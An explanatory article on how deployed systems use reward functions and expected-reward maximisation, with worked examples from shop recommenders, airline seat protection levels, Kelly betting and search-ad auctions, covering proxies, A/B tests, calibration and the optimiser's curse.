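# Reward functions and expected-reward optimisation in deployed systems

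## Reward functions and the algorithms that maximise them

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome of a decision. An optimiser is an algorithm that searches for the decision whose outcome scores highest. Companies use them together to rank posts in social feeds, choose advertisements, set prices and train chatbots. The people who build such a system write the reward function, but the highest-scoring behaviour the optimiser finds can be one that none of them had in mind.

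A situation is everything the system has on record when it decides, such as who is visiting, what they bought last month and what time it is. An action is one of the options open to the system, and an outcome is what happens next. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each situation. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected total reward. This is a case of maximum expected utility, an older principle from decision theory.

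"Expected" has an exact meaning here. The system must act before anyone knows the outcome, so it lists the outcomes that could follow an action, multiplies the reward of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

expected reward of an action = Σ (probability of an outcome × reward of that outcome)

The realised reward is the reward of the outcome that occurs after a choice. Because it is not known when the choice is made, the optimiser maximises the expected reward instead. If the optimiser's probabilities are right, the average realised reward approaches the expected reward over thousands of decisions.

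### One page, three products

Suppose an online shop has room for one product at the top of its page. It can show a novelty lamp, a kettle or a winter coat, and it has good estimates of how visitors respond to each.

| Product | Visitors who click | Visitors who buy | Margin per sale | Buyers who return it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 30% | 1% | £8 | 5% |
| Kettle | 15% | 3% | £10 | 5% |
| Coat | 20% | 2% | £30 | 50% |

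The margin is the price minus what the shop paid for the goods. When a buyer returns something, the shop loses that margin and pays £10 for postage and repacking.

In the coat example, the reward is margin net of returns. Of every hundred visitors, 98 buy nothing (reward £0), one buys the coat and keeps it (£30), and one buys it and sends it back (−£10). The expected reward per visitor is 0.98 × 0 + 0.01 × 30 + 0.01 × (−10), or 20p. This is an average, and no single visitor produces a reward of 20p.

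The same sum for all three products, under four different reward functions, comes out like this:

| Reward | Lamp | Kettle | Coat | Product shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per click | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Lamp |
| 1 per sale | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Kettle |
| Margin | £0.08 | £0.30 | £0.60 | Coat |
| Margin net of returns | £0.07 | £0.27 | £0.20 | Kettle |

The algorithm is identical in every row. It computes three numbers and shows the product with the largest.

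If the coat's return rate rises from 50% to 75%, each coat sold brings in £7.50 of margin on average and costs £7.50 in handling, so the shop earns nothing from coats. The first three rows of the table do not change. An optimiser with margin as its reward still scores the coat at 60p and shows it. Even at a return rate of 90%, when the shop loses an average of £6 on every coat it sells, the page still shows coats.

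A factor left out of the reward affects the choice only if it is correlated with something the reward includes. Theorists have proved versions of this under stated conditions. In the row for sales, a reward of 1 per sale does not include returns but still picks the kettle, which happens to be the most profitable product after returns as well. If the kettle were replaced by shoes with the same margin and the same 3% of buyers, but half of those buyers returned them, the sales reward would pick the shoes and the shop would earn nothing on them.

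Real shops use formulas of this kind. *OneRank* (2026), which describes a ranking system at the online marketplace Shopee, gives the score of a product as

score = a × P(click) × P(purchase) × price + b × P(click) × advertising revenue + c × relevance

where P stands for a predicted probability and relevance measures how well the product fits the search. The first part is expected sales value. Price stands where the example above has margin, and the formula has no separate term for returned goods. Shopee's engineers tune a, b and c to balance users' experience against business aims.

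### Where the reward enters

Shopee's formula is a score that the system computes each time it makes a choice, and Instagram's main feed works the same way. In *Baseline and Incremental*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how large trained models at Meta, Instagram's owner, predict several kinds of engagement (user activity such as likes, comments and viewing time) for each post that might appear. A formula multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the products. The stage they study scores a few hundred posts each time someone opens or refreshes the feed. Nobody trains the formula itself. To reward something new, an engineer adds a term to the formula, and the company can ship or undo that change in hours.

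A reward can also be used earlier, as a training signal. The system takes actions, and a training procedure uses the realised rewards to shift it towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The simplest version is the bandit, named after the slot machine. Each action is a lever with an unknown average payout, and pulling one lever doesn't affect the payouts of the others. In Murphy's example of online advertising, the situation is the web page the user has open, the action is the choice of advertisement, and the reward is a click.

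Reinforcement learning is the general form, in which an action can also change later situations. For example, a shopper who returns a disappointing coat may not visit again, and a reward based only on today's sale doesn't account for that. Training therefore uses the sum of rewards over time, usually multiplying each later reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. In Murphy's illustration, with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. If the factor is zero, only the immediate reward counts.

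*MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent system of this type at Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform. For each user, a small language model writes the settings of the system that recommends products, including the weights used to combine that system's predictions. The stated objective is the expected value of a business score built from outcomes such as clicks, purchases and amounts paid. But purchases can take days to arrive, and the company observes them only for the settings it served. So in the last stage of training, the model proposes settings, a replay environment runs them on stored data, and a reward model (a second trained model, which here predicts how well a list of products would do) supplies the reward. Once training ends, the language model writes settings without computing any reward. Its parameters now encode the objective, so changing the objective requires training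 the model again.

The remaining route is to state the goal in words. An operator can write to a language model, "help visitors choose, and recommend the kettle where it suits them", and the model produces text that more or less follows the instruction. This requires no probabilities or prices. How the model balances the two aims depends on the wording and on its earlier training, which may well have used rewards. One system can combine the routes. Taobao's engineers, for example, also state the task, the setting and the permitted choices in the model's prompt.

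### Trying actions that do not look best

The shop in the example had a table of probabilities, but a real shop has to estimate them from what visitors do, and early estimates can be badly wrong. If 3% of visitors buy the kettle, there is a 22% chance that none of the first fifty will. A system that always shows the product with the highest estimate would then estimate the kettle's probability as zero and never show it again, so it would never collect the sales that could correct the mistake.

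A learning system has to sometimes choose actions that look worse. The simplest method is to pick an action at random a fixed share of the time. If that share is 10% and there are two actions, the system chooses the better-looking one 95% of the time and the other 5%, however far apart their estimated rewards are. Boltzmann exploration makes these shares depend on the gap between the estimates. In Murphy's figures, estimated rewards of 4.9 and 5.1 lead to a split of 45% to 55%, while estimates of 1 and 9 leave the weaker action almost no chance of being chosen.

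Deployed systems run these trials on real users. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Chinese company Tencent did this on a short-video platform. One group of users got rankings from randomly drawn weights, and another got rankings from the best weights so far plus a little random noise. The engineers trained on equal amounts of data from both groups, while accepting that this sort of exploration can harm people's experience of the product. Taobao's engineers, by contrast, never show experimental settings to users, so their training depends on a reward model's estimates for lists of products that no one has seen.

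Even with exploration, an optimiser that compares many options by their estimated reward will tend to choose one whose estimate is too high. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) connect this with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their system, at the social media company ShareChat, maximises a cautious lower bound on the expected reward, so an option with little data needs a much higher estimate to be chosen.

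### Several aims in one number

Most companies have more than one aim, and they usually combine them in a weighted sum, as Shopee and Instagram do. They measure each aim, multiply it by a weight and add the results. Zhang and colleagues build Tencent's reward this way from viewing time, from the share of a video that the user watched, and from actions such as liking, sharing and commenting. Jeunen and colleagues point out that the method does not determine what the weights should be.

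The shop example shows how much depends on that. Suppose the manager wants profit after returns but also wants visitors to enjoy browsing, and clicks are the available measure of enjoyment. The reward becomes net margin plus a sum of money for each click. The kettle has the higher expected reward if a click is valued at less than about £1.33, and the lamp does if it is valued at more. The manager has to decide how much a visitor's enjoyment is worth to her in pounds, because she can't work it out from past sales.

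The coat never has the highest weighted sum, whatever value is given to a click. It is still a reasonable compromise because it gets more clicks than the kettle and earns more than the lamp. A weighted sum can select every such compromise only when the options form a suitably convex curve, and the coat lies just inside the line from kettle to lamp. Adding the aims together can therefore rule out an option whatever weights are chosen.

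Companies try to set weights from data. Tencent's engineers set theirs by studying which reactions were associated with more time in the app later. Meta tunes Instagram's weights with an automated search against a few "north-star metrics", its measures of the company's overall goals. ShareChat treats the weights themselves as the action and learns the ones that maximise an expected north-star reward, such as long-term retention or growth. These methods use measurements to set the weights, but someone must first choose the north star. A team that chose revenue, or users' own reports of whether their time was well spent, could get different weights from the same data.

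In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) derive the weights a platform should give to user behaviours such as clicks and likes. They assume that each item has a true value to the user, meaning the value the user would give it on reflection. When producers do not game the system, the weights that serve the user best are proportional to how sharply each behaviour separates better items from worse ones, divided by the variance of its prediction. If likes separate good from bad twice as well as clicks, but their predictions have four times the variance, a like should get half the weight of a click. Once producers can game the system, the best weights for users and for producers differ, because producers also do better when the weight falls on behaviours that are hard to manipulate. The result gives the best weights for each group, but the platform still has to choose between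 them. Milli and colleagues write that, in practice, employees usually set weights using experiments, user surveys and their own judgement.

Researchers have long asked whether a single number can capture everything people mean by a goal. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that it can. His "reward hypothesis" treats all goals and purposes as the maximisation of an expected total of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws attention to what those conditions exclude. A reward cannot represent two outcomes that cannot be compared, or two goods that share no common scale. A manager who thinks no number of kettle sales can make up for a loss of customer safety cannot express that by giving safety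 a weight in the reward. She can set a limit that the optimiser must stay within while it raises the reward, which engineers call a guardrail.

### Proxies and A/B tests

The manager's formula used clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a designer rewards in place of what she cares about. Most terms in most deployed rewards are proxies, because server logs don't record satisfaction. Zhang and colleagues give the standard example from news apps. Readers click on an enticing headline or cover picture, find nothing they want and leave at once, so a system rewarded only for clicks recommends a lot of clickbait.

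Proxies can also fail in less obvious ways. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post and how often that viewer likes posts in general. Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post. To correct for this, they keep the original prediction and add a separately weighted term for how far the post exceeds a baseline, such as the viewer's usual rate.

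Companies use A/B tests to find out whether such a change helps. They randomly assign users to different versions of the system and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Chen and colleagues ran four versions side by side, with the original term, the added term, both or neither. The version with both terms had better average results than either version with only one in 11 of the 13 comparisons they judged.

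An A/B test can repeat a mistake in the reward function if its measure of success has the same flaw. Suppose a shop shows a coat to 100,000 visitors and a kettle to another 100,000, then compares the margins after two weeks. The coat has brought in about £60,000 and the kettle £30,000, so the shop switches to the coat. In the third week, returns reduce those margins to £20,000 for the coat and £27,000 for the kettle.

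In two-week tests on five parts of Taobao, *MARS Technical Report* lists gains of up to 5.22% in the rate at which visits lead to purchases and 7.34% in the value of goods sold. Tencent's system raised time in the app by 2.55% and the rate of positive interactions by 9.65%. These are large effects for mature products, and good evidence that the optimisers work. But Tencent's engineers had chosen their reward weights for their link to later time in the app, so the 2.55% gain comes close to measuring the target itself. The tests did not directly measure long-term user satisfaction, which Zhang and colleagues give as the system's aim.

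## Airline seats: why the expected reward is what gets maximised

Airlines were maximising expected reward long before online shops existed. Their reward is ticket revenue, which they can read from their sales records. The aim is strictly profit, but McGill and van Ryzin point out in *Revenue Management* (1999), a survey of forty years of research, that revenue is usually a good enough substitute because most short-term costs are fixed and one more passenger costs very little.

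The problem of how many seats to sell at a discount dates from the early 1970s, when BOAC, a forerunner of British Airways, began offering "earlybird" fares to passengers who booked at least 21 days before departure. These fares could fill seats that would otherwise fly empty. But BOAC also had to hold back enough seats for customers who would book late and pay the full fare, without holding back so many that the plane left with empty seats. Reserving a fixed percentage didn't work, because booking patterns varied with the route, the season and the time of day.

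Ken Littlewood, an operations researcher at BOAC, proposed a solution in 1972. Guillaume Yon's *A Brief History of Revenue Management and Pricing*, written for INFORMS, explains that earlier booking models were designed to maximise the number of passengers. Littlewood changed the reward function to revenue. Under the earlier reward function, every passenger counts as 1, so there is no reason to hold back any seats if discount customers would fill the plane.

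### Littlewood's rule

Suppose a flight has 100 seats, a full fare of £400 and a discount fare of £150. Discount customers book first, and there are always enough of them to fill the plane. The number of full-fare customers is normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 12, so it falls between 28 and 52 on about two flights in three.

A discount customer now asks for a seat. Selling it brings in £150 for certain. Keeping it brings in £400 if a full-fare customer eventually needs it, and nothing otherwise. If the airline is already holding some seats back, the nth seat sells at full fare only when at least n full-fare customers turn up. So the airline should keep the nth seat as long as

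full fare × P(at least n full-fare customers) > discount fare

Dividing both sides by the full fare gives a critical probability of 150/400, or 0.375.

| Seat held back | Chance of selling it at full fare | Expected revenue from keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| 30th | 81% | £324 |
| 40th | 52% | £207 |
| 44th | 39% | £154 |
| 45th | 35% | £142 |
| 50th | 21% | £86 |

Keeping the 44th seat for a full-fare customer earns slightly more on average than selling it at the discount, and keeping the 45th earns slightly less. The airline therefore keeps 44 seats, its "protection level", and offers the other 56 at the discount. It keeps four more than the average number of full-fare customers because a missed full-fare sale costs it £250, while a kept seat that goes unsold costs it only £150. If the discount fare were £200, the two losses would be equal and the airline would keep exactly 40.

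According to McGill and van Ryzin, the derivation assumes that discount customers all book first, that demand for one fare is independent of demand for the other, that nobody cancels or books as a group, and that each flight can be treated separately. In simulations they cite, the rule still worked well when the order of booking was slightly different. Later researchers found that the independence assumption causes much more trouble.

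Airlines calculate expected revenue in advance. A large reservations system in the 1990s handled up to 5,000 transactions a second, too many to evaluate each request from scratch, so it only checked whether a fare was still open.

### A flight with 30 full-fare customers

On one day, only 30 full-fare customers come. The airline has sold 56 discount tickets, so it takes in 56 × £150 + 30 × £400 = £20,400, and 14 seats fly empty. If it had kept only 30 seats for full-fare customers, it would have sold those 14 at the discount and taken in £22,500, so keeping 44 looks like a £2,100 mistake.

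The decision was still right, because the airline knew only the probabilities while discount customers were booking. By its figures, 30 or fewer full-fare customers come on about one flight in five. Keeping 44 seats brings in an average of £23,180 a flight, and keeping 30 brings in £21,960. A manager who keeps 30 seats from then on because of the bad day loses an average of about £1,220 a flight.

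On a single flight, chance can easily obscure a difference of that size. With 44 seats kept, revenue has a standard deviation of about £3,330. But the average over 1,000 independent flights has a standard deviation of only £105, so the better policy almost certainly earns more over a year of flights. McGill and van Ryzin use this argument to justify maximising expected revenue. They accept that taking a booking now is less risky than waiting for a better one, but an airline makes such decisions millions of times a year. The argument depends on good estimates, and even when these are careful, the option that looks best tends to earn less than estimated.

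The bad flight is also useful as data. Van Ryzin and McGill's *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization* describes a method that adjusts protection levels using only a record of how often the protected seats fill. Suppose there are two fares and the current step size is four seats. After a flight on which full-fare customers fill all the protected seats, the airline raises the level by 0.625 × 4, or 2.5 seats. After any other flight, it lowers the level by 0.375 × 4, or 1.5 seats. The flight with 30 full-fare customers therefore lowers the level by 1.5 seats, as a flight with 43 would have. The rises and falls balance when the protected seats fill on 37.5% of flights, which is Littlewood's condition. The steps shrink over time, and van Ryzin and McGill prove that the level settles at the best value.

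### Choosing only once

Averages are little comfort to someone who will make a decision only once. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an argument for maximising an expectation that does not need repetition. They imagined a person ranking gambles and assumed four things about her ranking:

- She can compare any two gambles.
- Her preferences do not run in circles.
- If she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
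- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

They proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she had given each outcome a number and were maximising the expected value of that number. Her preferences determine the numbers, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

An airline that uses revenue as its reward assumes that every extra pound is worth the same as the last, which the theorem does not imply. A manager who prefers a certain £150 to a 39% chance of £400 can still satisfy all four conditions, because £400 may be worth less than about 2.6 times as much to her as £150. The conditions can also fail. The shop manager who would not trade her customers' safety for any number of kettle sales violates the third.

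### Risks that do not average out

Maximising expected revenue suits seat sales because each sale is small. Suppose an airline could save £6,000 a flight by skipping a check, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each time of losing £50 million. The expected loss is £5,000, so an optimiser that maximises expected profit skips the check. After 1,000 flights there is a 90% chance that the airline has saved £6 million and lost nothing. If the true chance were 1 in 5,000, the expected loss would be £10,000 a flight, more than the saving, but the airline could hardly tell this from 1,000 flights without a loss. And if a £50 million loss would bankrupt the airline, it could not recover the money on later flights.

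A recession or an epidemic can also cut demand on all flights at once. If the revenues of any two flights have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the average over 1,000 flights is about £1,060 instead of £105, and adding more flights hardly reduces it. The expected revenue is the same, but the airline can no longer count on getting close to it.

A different problem arises when stakes compound. A gambler or investor who loses money has less to stake next time, whereas an empty seat today doesn't make tomorrow's plane smaller. If a bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time, staking everything on every bet maximises expected wealth, which grows by 20% a bet. After ten bets, expected wealth is 6.2 times the starting sum, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of having nothing and a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times the starting sum.

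In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out which stake makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet, the Kelly criterion is to stake a fraction of current wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 20%. After 100 bets, a gambler with typical luck has about 7.5 times her starting money. She is still maximising an expected reward, but the reward is the logarithm of her wealth rather than the wealth itself.

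The logarithm is a concave reward, meaning that each extra pound adds less than the one before. Concave rewards make an optimiser cautious. Another cautious objective is conditional value at risk, the average outcome over some worst share of cases, such as the worst tenth. Here is what happens to the flight above under three objectives:

| What the airline maximises | Seats kept | Average revenue | Average over the worst tenth of flights |
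|---|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue | 44 | £23,180 | £15,980 |
| Expected square root of the revenue from each seat | 37 | £22,880 | £17,030 |
| Average over the worst tenth of flights | 22 | £20,360 | £19,090 |

The most cautious policy costs about £2,820 a flight on average. A company with one plane and a loan payment due might reasonably pay that. For a large airline it is mostly a waste, because good and bad results on different flights largely cancel out. Applying the square root to each seat separately has a similar flaw, since £400 is trivial to a company with billions in revenue.

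### What American Airlines gained

American Airlines introduced its "super saver" fares in 1977, shortly before the United States deregulated air travel. Passengers had to book 30 days ahead and stay over a weekend. American set these conditions to keep business travellers, who rarely met them, on the full fare, not because discount passengers cost less to carry. After deregulation, low-cost rivals such as People Express forced American to offer cheap seats much more widely, and it needed a systematic way to decide how many to offer. The INFORMS history dates American's first optimiser for two fares, inspired by Littlewood's work, to 1982 and its complete system to 1988.

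Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow (1992), in *Yield Management at American Airlines*, describe how the company divided the problem into overbooking, discount seats and traffic management across its network. American estimated the benefit at $1.4 billion over three years and expected more than $500 million a year after that.

These are the airline's own estimates, and the subsidiary that built the models also sold decision software to other companies. The estimates get some support from Donald Burr, the head of rival airline People Express. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture quotes him as saying that his airline made money from the day it started until American attacked it with "Ultimate Super Savers", and then began losing $50 million a month. But People Express was gone by 1987, before American finished its full system, so the full system can't have caused the collapse.

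A hotel trial provides a cleaner measurement because it included a comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that China Lodging Group used reinforcement learning to supply one input to a conventional optimiser, which then set protection levels for five groups of customers. The analysts compared five pilot hotels with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other hotels used to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8%, though the sample was small.

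### The spiral-down effect

An airline has to estimate full-fare demand, and the obvious evidence is past full-fare sales. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) showed that estimating demand this way can make revenue fall repeatedly.

Some customers would pay the full fare but buy a discount ticket if they can get one. When the airline releases a few more discount seats, some of these customers take them, and full-fare sales drop. The airline concludes that full-fare demand is weaker than it thought, so Littlewood's rule gives a lower protection level. This releases more discount seats, and full-fare sales drop again. The airline does the optimisation correctly every time, but uses a customer model that wrongly leaves out this switching between fares.

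In a conference version of the work, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) give an example with 100 seats, a full fare of 1 and a discount fare of 0.7. The manager believes that about 75 discount customers will come, followed by about 75 full-fare customers. In fact, about 50 people will buy only the discount fare, the next 50 will take whichever fare is cheaper, and the last 50 will buy only the full fare. The best protection level is 95, which brings in about 96.5 a flight. The manager's model gives a level of 70, which would bring in about 91 if she kept it.

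Instead she updates her estimate after each flight, using the number of full-fare tickets sold. In ten simulated runs that start with all 100 seats protected, the number of protected seats falls to the worst possible value. At that point the airline sells nearly every seat at the discount and makes about 70, much less than if she had ignored the data.

She can't see the problem in her sales records, because each forecast of weak full-fare sales helps cause them. The shop that stopped showing the kettle was stuck in a similar way. Van Ryzin and McGill's proof doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that full-fare demand stays the same however many seats the airline reserves for full-fare passengers.

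The remedy is to model how customers choose between the fares on offer. That requires records of what each customer saw as well as what she bought, but most airlines' systems recorded only bookings. According to the INFORMS history, large airlines put off the change until the late 2000s, when low-cost carriers sold cheap tickets without restrictions and comparison websites showed them to everyone. As recently as 2025, *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* called the assumption of independent fare classes unrealistic and proposed models to avoid the spiral.

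### Airline pricing in 2025 and 2026

Many airlines still use an extension of Littlewood's idea that covers up to 26 fare classes on a flight. Others set a bid price for each flight, which is the value of its next seat. They accept a booking for two connecting flights only if the fare is at least the sum of the two bid prices. If those are £90 and £110, the airline refuses a through fare of £180.

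Newer systems set the price itself. Airlines have traditionally had one team draw up a list of fares and another decide which to keep open. Leff (2026), in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs*, reports that Delta wants to merge these jobs, so that software generates one price for each request when it arrives. Delta first let a system from the company Fetcherr control a small share of its domestic seats, then expanded the tests. Delta told Congress that it does not use customers' personal data to set individual fares. Leff accepts that this is true today but considers the answer misleading, because Delta had told its investors about offers made to "you, the individual".

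The arithmetic is close to Littlewood's. The expected gain from quoting a price is

P(customer buys at that price) × (price − expected value of keeping the seat)

Suppose a customer has a 50% chance of buying at £300 and an 80% chance of buying at £200. On a busy flight, where keeping the seat is worth £154, the expected gain is £73 at the higher price and £37 at the lower, so the system quotes £300. On a quiet flight, where the seat would otherwise go empty, the expected gains are £150 and £160, so it quotes £200. Constantin (2026), in *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes*, describes this pattern at airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic. Bargains are disappearing on popular routes, while fares on quieter ones may fall. The calculation treats rivals' prices as fixed, although rivals may also use software that learns.

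A wrong customer model is still a danger with modern learning methods. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) tests a reinforcement learning system that learns with the help of a customer-choice model. When simulated customers behaved as the model assumed, the system earned $10,657, compared with $10,330 for a comparison system. When their sensitivity to price followed a slightly different curve, the system lost $36, while the comparison system made $402.

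## Online advertising: ranking by expected revenue

A search engine has a fraction of a second to decide which ads to show beside a set of results, and it makes that decision billions of times a day. Most advertisers on a search engine pay only when a user clicks their ad, and each bids the most it will pay for a click. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google's auction combines these bids with an estimate of the probability that the user will click. The auction determines which ads appear, in what order, and what each click costs.

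### Bid times click probability

Suppose someone searches for running shoes and the page has room for one ad. A watchmaker and a shoe shop both want the space.

| Ad | Bid per click | Probability of a click | Bid × probability | Clicks in 1,000 displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchmaker | £4.00 | 1% | 4p | 10 |
| Shoe shop | £1.50 | 4% | 6p | 40 |

If advertisers paid their full bids, showing the watch ad a thousand times would bring in about £40, and showing the shoe ad a thousand times would bring in about £60. The shoe shop wins with less than half the watch seller's bid because the search engine earns money only when somebody clicks.

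The shoe ad has a 96% chance of earning nothing on any one display, and a 36% chance of getting no clicks in 25 displays. Like an airline selling seats, the search engine bases its decisions on average revenue.

In the usual form of the auction, the winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have won, instead of its full bid. For the shoe shop, that is 4p ÷ 0.04, or £1. This gives advertisers much less reason to bid below what a click is worth to them. The search engine therefore expects to earn 4p from the display, and the winning score of 6p is only an upper limit on expected revenue.

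### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 4% of the displays it gives a 4% chance of a click should get one. Richardson and Pospisil (2021), in *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it*, give ad clicks at Google as an example of where calibration is needed.

An ad auction multiplies each ad's click probability by its bid, so the probabilities need to be accurate, whereas a page that sorted ads by click probability alone would only need to get their order right. If the system estimated the watch's click probability at 2% instead of 1%, it would still correctly rank the shoes as more likely to get a click, but the watch would score 8p and win. Its advertiser would pay £3 a click, and only 1% of displays would actually get a click, so the search engine would earn 3p a display instead of 4p.

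An error in a predicted click probability can cost the search engine money even when the right ad wins. If the system predicted an 8% chance of a click on the shoe ad, the shoe shop would still win but would pay only 4p ÷ 0.08, or 50p a click, and the search engine would lose half its revenue. Doubling both ads' probabilities would change neither the winner nor the price, because the errors would cancel. But it would inflate the shoe ad's score to 12p, so the shoe ad would wrongly beat an ad that pays 7p just to appear.

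The model that McMahan and colleagues describe had a coefficient for each of billions of features, such as words in the query or the ad. To predict whether a user would click, it added up the coefficients that applied and converted the total into a probability. After each display, it adjusted those coefficients in proportion to its error. If it had predicted 4%, it raised them in proportion to 0.96 when the user clicked and lowered them in proportion to 0.04 when the user did not. These adjustments balance when 4% of users click, so the prediction settles there.

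Clicks are rare, so Google's engineers saved computing time by training on every search that led to an ad click and only a fraction of the others. Without a correction, this would make the predicted click rates far too high. If they kept one unclicked display in ten, an ad with a true click rate of 2% would seem to have a rate of 17%. They therefore gave extra weight to each unclicked display they kept, which in this example would mean counting it ten times.

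They also compared predicted with observed click rates on different slices of the data and adjusted the predictions to match the observed rates. They could not prove that this would always help, because the predictions influence which ads appear, and so which clicks the system can learn from.

### The optimiser's curse

A system's click-rate estimates can be correct on average across all ads and still be too high for the ads it chooses. Suppose ten ads have the same bid and a true click rate of 2%. The system estimates each rate from limited data with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 1.5% and 2.5%. If it shows the ad with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 2.8%, although users click on the ad only 2% of the time.

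Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that the chosen option falls short of its estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. Choosing the top-ranked ad favours both good ads and ads whose estimates are too high. The average shortfall grows with the number of options. With three equally good ads, the winner's estimate averages 2.4%, and with a thousand it averages 3.6%. In a 2007 correction to some of their figures, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the shortfall shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

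If the ten ads are equal, picking any of them does no harm. But suppose an eleventh ad has run for years and has a known click rate of 2.5%. It is the best choice, yet there is an 82% chance that at least one of the other ten has an estimate above 2.5%. The system would usually choose a worse ad that it has less data on.

*Calibration Matters*, a paper on advertising systems, calls the same problem "maximization bias". The paper explains that the bias persists even when the prediction for every ad is unbiased, because the model's calibration matters on the ads selected using its own predictions. The error then affects both the bids and what advertisers pay.

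The usual correction is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar ads, and to pull harder when there is less data:

corrected estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)

k = variance of the true rates ÷ (variance of the true rates + variance of the estimate's error)

The ten identical ads all have the same true rate, so k is 0 and every estimate becomes 2%. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the same as the error's, k would be one half and an estimate of 2.8% would become 2.4%.

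The correction can change which ad wins. With the same average and spread of true rates, an established ad might have an estimate of 2.6% with a standard error of 0.1 points, and a new ad an estimate of 3.0% with a standard error of 1 point. The correction lowers the established ad's estimate only to 2.58%, but lowers the new ad's to 2.2%.

The full method, which statisticians call hierarchical Bayesian analysis, uses data on all the ads to estimate the average and the spread. Smith and Winkler also used it, as the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes. The method works only as well as those estimates. It also makes an excellent new ad look ordinary at first, so the system still has to show some ads to learn about them. To help with this, McMahan and colleagues built a quick-to-compute "uncertainty score" based on how much data the model had on each feature of an ad. In a test with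 simulated clicks, predictions with high scores had larger errors.

### Users who learn to ignore ads

Even a perfect estimate of an ad's click probability today does not account for how the ad affects later clicks. Google's researchers call it ads blindness when people stop looking at ads after seeing many poor ones, and sightedness when people become more willing to click after seeing good ones.

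A short experiment can miss the revenue lost as users gradually click on fewer ads. Suppose a search engine adds one more ad to each page and revenue immediately rises by 10%. Over the following months, users gradually become 12% less likely to click, with half of that decline in the first 60 days. After two weeks, revenue is still up 8%. It falls below its original level after about four months and ends about 3% below it.

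*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured such effects. The researchers ran an A/B test with different ads, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had seen before. An earlier period with identical ads confirmed that the groups had started out alike. Running the A/B test for longer was not enough, because the immediate effect of showing different ads varied with the season and with other changes to the system, which could hide the slower change in users.

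This method gave results only after the treatment ended, which could take months. To follow the change as it happened, the researchers ran another experiment alongside the main one. Each day they took a fresh sample of browsers that normally got the standard ads and gave them the experimental version for that day only. They compared this sample with browsers that had been getting the experimental version for weeks. Both groups got the same version that day, so the difference between them showed what users had learned. Across ten changes to the number or ranking of ads, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

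*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) traces the change to the quality of the ads that people had seen or clicked, including the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google used this relationship to predict long-run effects from quick measurements, and included the predictions in its measure for judging experiments. In 2011 it also changed the ranking function to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad, which gave more weight to users' satisfaction after a click.

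On phones, the long-run effects were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads in its search results by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but they do not publish the revenue figures. The evidence for the learning effect itself is stronger, because the effect appeared in repeated randomised experiments and a simple model based on ad quality predicted it across many changes. The effects of changes to the look of the page were harder to predict. Each study took about three months, so the researchers had few data points to build the model with.

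Reversals like the one in the example are unusual. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts from 15 online platforms largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually point the same way. In 200 tests at Netflix, a decision made at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The number of ads is one of the harder cases. In a long experiment at the music service Pandora, some effects after a year were more than double those at two months. Estimates of the long-term effects from ordinary records, made without using the random assignment, were often biased and sometimes in the wrong direction.

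### What the large systems maximise

Google and Meta now use broader scores than bid times click probability. Google calls its score Ad Rank. In the company's published description, it combines the bid with the expected click rate, the ad's relevance, the quality of the page it leads to and the context of the search. Ads that fall below a minimum do not appear. Meta's published formula is

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

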